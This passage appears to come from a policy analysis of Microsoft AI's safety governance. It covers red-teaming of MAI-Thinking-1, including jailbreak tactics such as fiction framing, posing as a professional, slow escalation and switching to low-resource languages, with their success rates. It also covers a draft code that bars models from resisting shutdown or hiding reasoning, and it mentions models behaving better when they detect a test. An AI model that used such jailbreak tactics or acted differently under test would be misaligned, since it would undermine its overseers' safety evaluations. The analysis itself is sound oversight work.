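MAI-Image-2 used the same filters. Reviewers also examined more than 2,000 of its images by hand and found very few that were potentially harmful. One showed a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The filters blocked all sexualised content involving children. The team rated the model's risk as low, in line with MAI-Image-1, and kept the existing safeguards.

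Microsoft describes these results in phrases such as "a small subset" and gives no failure rates. Even if reviewers had found no harmful images in a random sample of 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence. A popular image generator could produce many harmful images at that rate, so the later safeguards matter.

Before the public preview on Foundry, the team ran central evaluations and added classifiers for prompts and images, with stricter filtering of pictures involving children. In Bing Image Creator, the consumer product, automatic evaluators check users' requests, and hidden instructions tell the model to be cautious in doubtful cases. Other AI systems, called image judges, examine the finished pictures. Assessment teams reviewed the test results at every release checkpoint.

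### Copilot Health

Copilot Health is a separate space in Copilot where people can combine their health questions, medical records and wearable data. The Microsoft AI Health Team developed it, so Suleyman's division apparently still builds some applications, even though Andreou runs Copilot.

Copilot Health went through a Sensitive Uses review because health information is sensitive. Working with ORA, the team identified two main risks. The product might rely on poor sources, or it might answer before it has enough information. For example, a user who mentions calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice completely.

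To deal with poor sources, the Copilot Health team used a credibility framework from the US National Academy of Medicine and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It also designed the product to ask follow-up questions about details such as how long a symptom has lasted. Over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries evaluated the product, along with members of the public. The team also ran large automated tests and red-teamed the product, which means deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses.

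In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected users in the United States aged 18 and over, the group it had studied beforehand. The limited release reduced risk while the team collected feedback. The review shaped the product, since both of its main risks led to specific design changes. But the case study doesn't report accuracy scores or the clinicians' conclusions, so readers can't tell how well those changes worked.

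### MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 can do many more things than the image models, and its developers listed more risks: harmful content, misuse in cyberattacks and the risks of agentic use. Microsoft AI's technical report on the model, *MAI-Thinking-1*, also contains far more numbers.

The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours those that score well. For safety training, they mixed harmful requests, which the model should at least partly refuse, with borderline requests that sound risky but should be answered. AI judges penalised both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) links this approach to humanist superintelligence, arguing that a model that refuses legitimate requests isn't truly serving people.

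If the safety judge found that an answer broke policy, the answer received the lowest possible score, however good it was otherwise. In an audit of answers that broke policy, the system that rated general quality still gave 87.8% of them at least 3 out of 5, so averaging the safety and quality scores could have rewarded unsafe answers.

Over fifteen rounds, Microsoft AI's own red-teamers carried out more than 2,170 attack scenarios, each lasting five to ten conversational turns. They often succeeded by presenting a request as fiction, posing as a qualified professional or escalating slowly from a harmless start. The developers used these findings in further training. For the highest-priority problems, attacks succeeded about 22% less often against the final candidate than before the fixes.

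Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model separately. They found that it reliably refused some requests in English but would answer them in Yoruba, Burmese, Malay and several other languages. More training data in those languages closed much of the gap, but not all of it.

The developers also tested MAI-Thinking-1 on about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. Simple attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, attacks that combined several techniques 17.6%, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies 26.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a leading competitor, was about as resistant, with rates of 3.0%, 17.4% and 25.1%, though its figures include its provider's own safety filters.

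Microsoft AI promotes the model for agentic coding and had identified agentic risks, but its internal red-teamers did not test agentic tool use. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model's page in the Foundry catalogue, warns that the company hasn't evaluated it for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls. Customers who connect the model to tools are responsible for securing those tools. Microsoft has thus handled part of the agentic risk by narrowing the recommended use and has left the rest to customers.

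Selected customers got the model in a private preview in June 2026. Microsoft opened a public preview on 12 August.

### Did MAI-Thinking-1 go through the Framework?

No document from the launch shows that the model went through the Framework's deeper assessment. The core of that assessment is structured tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure how much a model could help someone who wanted, for example, to build a weapon. The technical report puts these tests "out of scope for this release". Microsoft AI did run refusal tests, but these don't measure dangerous capabilities, because a model can refuse most harmful requests and still have the knowledge to answer them. The launch post, model card, data summary and catalogue page don't mention the Framework or give a risk level.

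Microsoft may have run the leading-indicator tests without publishing them, or it may have decided that the model was out of scope. The amount of computing used in training makes the second explanation plausible. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate counts six operations for each parameter and each token, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and a token is a word or part of one. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for any one token, so the estimate for pretraining is:

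6 × 35 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The exact parameter count, 34.7 billion, gives a training compute of 6.2 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Microsoft AI then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which brings the total to about 7.0 × 10²⁴, or 70% of the EU threshold.

Multiplying the hardware figures gives a similar total of 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. Pretraining ran on 8,192 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at about 20% of that peak. Microsoft AI reports losing 51 hours, or 10% of the run, to overheads, which leaves about 459 productive hours.

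Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning, which would have to add about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach the EU threshold. That is a large amount, but it is possible because the biggest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips. The model probably fell below the threshold, though only a full count of operations from Microsoft could show for certain. California and New York have their own definitions of a frontier model.

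### The blanks in the model card

A model card is a short public document that describes a model's abilities, limits and intended uses. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, from June 2026, leaves six fields blank: training time, output formats, supported language, additional assets, acceptable use policy and public data summary. Under safety techniques, it says only that Microsoft AI built the model on humanist superintelligence principles and refers readers to the technical report.

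Later documents filled some of these gaps. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) appeared on 12 August, the day Microsoft put the model on the EU market, which may explain why there was no summary in June. It lists the languages in the training data, mainly English, but not the languages the model supports. The catalogue page gives text as the output format. It also mentions an "applicable acceptable use policy" without identifying it, and refers to a list of evaluated languages in a "§2.5" that isn't on the page.

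Neither document gives the training time or the additional assets. The technical report's figures imply that pretraining took about 510 hours, or three weeks, but they don't cover the later stages.

The model card lists July 2025 as the training cut-off, but according to the data summary, Microsoft collected some training data as late as July 2026, a month after the model's release. Both dates could be right if Microsoft kept training the model between the private and public previews, but the catalogue still lists the version as 2026-06-01. Asked on the form whether it used personal data to train the model, Microsoft didn't answer yes or no and wrote only that it "follows applicable laws and best practices".

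## How far do Suleyman's principles and the company's rules match?

Suleyman's essays and interviews don't bind anyone at Microsoft. His principles come closest to a written rule in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that sets out how MAI models should behave. Company policies already in force overlap with some of his principles by limiting human-like behaviour in products and committing Microsoft to pause work on a model it can't make safe. But they don't restrict models to particular domains, and they don't yet define how much risk of losing control is too much.

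### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI released the draft on 14 September 2026 and opened a six-week public consultation, which it announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the document took five to six months to prepare and that Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

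*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the order of authority that the code sets for models. The code ranks first, followed by the policies of operators (the organisations and individuals that build products on MAI models) and then the preferences of users. Web pages, files, tool outputs and other AI systems have no authority by default, so a model should ignore an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

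Operators and users can't override the code's red lines. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that these prohibit help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, malicious deepfakes, and deception or collusion to escape human oversight. A model must also never resist when authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down.

Several rules deal with agents. A model working by itself must have an agreed stopping condition and needs new authorisation to continue past it. It should have only the system permissions the job requires, and it can't expand its own goals. An agent allowed to repair one program, for example, couldn't decide to rewrite the others, and any helper agent it started would have at least the same limits. If a model can complete a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

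This last rule brings the code closer to Anthropic's constitution than Suleyman's criticism suggests. He objected to the constitution, which invites Claude to be a "conscientious objector", but his own division's draft also tells a model to leave work unfinished when it conflicts with the code's rules. The two companies justify refusal differently. An MAI model would refuse because the code outranks the operator, while Anthropic encourages Claude to treat the constitution's values as its own. Both companies also want a model to accept human correction when it refuses a task.

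The red line on cyberattacks may be hard to apply as drafted. Gibson's summary lists exploit code and intrusion procedures among the things a model may not produce. Security teams write exploit code to test their own systems, so a strict reading would limit how they could use a model like MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which Microsoft AI launched two months after the draft.

Microsoft AI had not adopted the code when it opened the consultation, and wrote in the preface that it was not using the code to train its models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft AI claims in MAI-Thinking-1's model card that it built the model on humanist superintelligence principles, but it released the model three months before the draft code. The developers may have followed similar ideas, but outsiders had no published code to check the model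 against.

### What the code leaves to other rules

The code covers only MAI models. Its glossary excludes other models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so its protection depends on which model a product is running. For example, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is built into GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The code would apply to that model but not to the whole assistant, so if Copilot passed a request to another company's model, the code would not cover the answer.

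Hennis also reports that the code doesn't replace internal safety, legal or governance processes, or change obligations under law, contracts or the policies of particular services. An MAI model that followed the code perfectly would therefore still need to meet the Responsible AI Standard and pass the company's reviews.

The order of authority doesn't include the Standard. That makes sense, because the order governs whose instructions a model follows, while the Standard covers what employees must do before releasing the model. The two could still conflict if, for example, ORA approved a health product on condition that it answered certain urgent questions, but the code had led developers to train the underlying model to refuse them. Ranking the code above operators and users wouldn't settle whether ORA or the developers had to give way.

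Microsoft AI calls the code a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models perform today. Microsoft uses the same phrase for its company-wide AI principles. The Standard supports those principles with requirements and reviews that turn broad aims into work for particular teams. The code has no comparable system yet. Hennis advises customers to treat the code as evidence of the vendor's position and not as a control, since they can't rely on a control they can't verify. But some of its clauses, such as the stopping condition and the ban on hiding actions from auditors, are specific enough for customers to test.

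### Human likeness

Company policy matches Suleyman's principles most clearly on human likeness. Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to use techniques that prevent anthropomorphic behaviour, which makes a system seem like a person. It also limits emotional entanglement between users and AI. These aims closely resemble those of Suleyman's essay against seemingly conscious AI, but this doesn't show that the essay led to the policy.

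The Sensitive Interactions Policy also fills a gap left by the Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft handles risks too small in scale for the Framework through its broader governance programme. A user's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot would be unlikely to meet the Framework's test. Suleyman's larger fear, of a mass movement for AI rights, doesn't clearly fit either policy, because it concerns the combined effect of many products on politics. A reviewer looking at one product could miss that effect because they found nothing seriously wrong with the product itself.

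However, several Copilot features make it more likely to seem conscious. In October 2025, two months after Suleyman's essay and while he still ran the product, Microsoft gave Copilot a longer memory and an optional animated character called Mico, which reacts during voice conversations. Microsoft AI also advertises MAI-Voice-2 for its "expressive" speech. Memory and an engaging personality are on Suleyman's list of capacities that can create an illusion of consciousness.

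These features don't necessarily break the policy. Mico is a cartoon shape, and a user can enjoy talking to it without thinking that it has feelings. Memory also has ordinary uses, such as saving people from repeating their dietary needs. But even if teams add each feature for a good reason, the combination can be something that many users treat as a person. Suleyman's rule against claims of suffering would catch only the most obvious cases. To check the rest, Microsoft would need to measure how users respond over weeks or months, for example whether they become more attached to Copilot or see less of other people.

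### Limited scope

In his essay on humanist superintelligence, Suleyman preferred systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific". Many MAI models fit that description, since they transcribe speech, generate voices or make images. MAI-Thinking-1 doesn't fit it, because Microsoft AI promotes the model for complex problems in general and coding in particular, and developers can use it for almost any text task.

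This doesn't strictly contradict the essay. Suleyman was describing superintelligence, which MAI-Thinking-1 is not, and his phrase "tend towards" allows exceptions. But he thought limits mattered most for the most capable systems, and his division's main reasoning model is its broadest model.

No rule Microsoft has described would have stopped the division from building it. Under the Standard, teams should identify a model's uses and risks, and the Framework adds tests when a model shows strong general abilities. Under both, breadth is a reason for closer review, not a fault.

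The code instead limits a model to the task an operator requests, whatever else the model can do. This fits a commercial general-purpose model more easily, but it offers weaker protection than a narrow system would. A model that only transcribes speech can't plan a cyberattack even if its training fails. If a general model can plan one, safety depends on the model following its rules and on people restricting its access to tools.

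### Control

Suleyman and the company agree that people must be able to control AI, and the draft code is more detailed on this than his essays. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the code bars models from hiding their reasoning or resisting shutdown. Visible reasoning helps people spot a problem early, though a model's written explanation can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

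The Framework has no risk levels for loss of control yet, so testers can look for warning signs but have no agreed definition of failure. The code does set a standard, "Never resist shutdown", but it is absolute, and no finite number of tests can show that a model meets it.

A usable rule would have to state how much evidence is enough. If a model obeyed every shutdown instruction in 3,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts email but not for thousands of agents with access to a company's servers. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model that detected the test might behave better than usual.

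In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman dismissed an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity as "not really a helpful frame". He may be right that nobody can estimate that number well. Microsoft will still need to define a tolerable level of failure, or a clear alternative, before it can decide whether a model passes a test for loss of control.

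### Stopping

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports a more direct pledge than Suleyman made in his essay on humanist superintelligence. Under both the pledge and the Framework, Microsoft should sometimes stop developing a model. Suleyman's pledge covers more, because a system would only have to be potentially rogue, whereas the Framework depends on formal risk ratings.

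The Framework is a stronger commitment than Suleyman's pledge on weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, because it defines risk levels for them. It defines none for loss of control, the danger his pledge addresses. Executives could still stop a project that worried them, but no test score would require them to.

The code's stopping condition ends one model's work on one task, while the Framework can halt the development of the model itself. An agent that stops promptly when told to is useful evidence of control, but executives need other evidence to decide whether to train a more capable successor.

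### Who has authority over MAI models?

Even without a formal role in governance, Suleyman has considerable power to shape MAI models' behaviour before any central reviewer sees the models. His division trains them, published the code and will revise it after the consultation.

Suleyman's part in the final decisions is harder to establish. Neither the transparency report nor the Framework lists him or one of his deputies as a member of the Responsible AI Council or as one of the "Executive Officers" who decide on high-risk models. Even if someone from Microsoft AI does sit on the Council, that person would have a say in its decisions but might not be able to block them.

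Copilot Health is the clearest published case of ORA influencing one of the division's products, but Microsoft doesn't describe a disagreement in the case study or say that ORA delayed the launch. With MAI-Image-1, testing led to stricter filters, but Microsoft doesn't credit ORA with ordering the change. These cases show that review can improve a product. A case in which ORA overruled Microsoft AI would be better evidence of ORA's authority, but Microsoft's published case studies don't include one.

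### Independent checks

Some of Microsoft's checks come from people who don't build the models. Under the Framework, experts outside the development team take part in the deeper assessment, and internal auditors can examine how staff apply the Framework. The central AI Red Team and outside vendors also tested MAI-Thinking-1. But all of these people work for Microsoft or under contract to it, and Microsoft's experts decide whether a deeper assessment needs outsiders.

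Suleyman has called for more than this. He told Herrera that laboratories should coordinate on safety, which "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Suleyman replied that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years and still had to find a neutral third party, define the work, set a start date and settle details with regulators.

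Those are real obstacles to permanent evaluators inside a company, but they don't prevent Microsoft from publishing more of its own results, such as a risk level for MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman also declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact between laboratories. Nadella publicly supported a slower pace, and Bishop quotes him as welcoming "deliberate pacing".

Outside ratings offer limited help. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, left Microsoft out of both 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, which grades leading AI companies. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, included Microsoft when it scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies commonly failed to specify the capabilities that would make them pause development. SaferAI judged written commitments,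 so a low score doesn't prove that a company's models are dangerous. Microsoft has since revised its Framework, but its lack of levels for loss of control is a similar weakness.

### Two or three months behind the frontier

In December 2026 Suleyman said that Microsoft was deliberately staying two or perhaps three months behind the most advanced models, because "the cost of being at the absolute frontier is very high". Lichtenberg presents the remark as part of Suleyman's concern for safety, but Suleyman didn't say whether by "cost" he meant money, danger or both.

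The financial argument for staying slightly behind the leading companies is that the first to reach a new level of ability pays for many failed experiments, some of which a follower can avoid. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so it can sell advanced AI without having trained it. Falling a few months behind therefore costs Microsoft less than it would cost a company that depended entirely on its own models.

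Staying behind could also make Microsoft safer. If a leading model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, Microsoft could look for the same flaw before releasing its own model. Its models would probably add less new danger, because people could already use models with similar abilities elsewhere.

But three months is little time to learn from other companies' mistakes. The Framework requires Microsoft to repeat its leading-indicator tests only every six months, twice the longest delay Suleyman mentioned. A company that follows the leaders also puts pressure on them to keep advancing, and it soon reaches the same abilities. Suleyman expects training runs with 1,000 times today's computing power, so a fixed delay would do little to limit how capable Microsoft's models eventually become.

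It's also uncertain how much of the delay Microsoft chose. OpenAI's contract restricted Microsoft's training until October 2025, and the following month Suleyman predicted that his new team would need a year or two to produce frontier models. Microsoft would probably have been behind in December 2026 whatever Suleyman preferred. Its restraint will be easier to judge once Microsoft AI can train a model that would take the lead and has to decide whether to release it.
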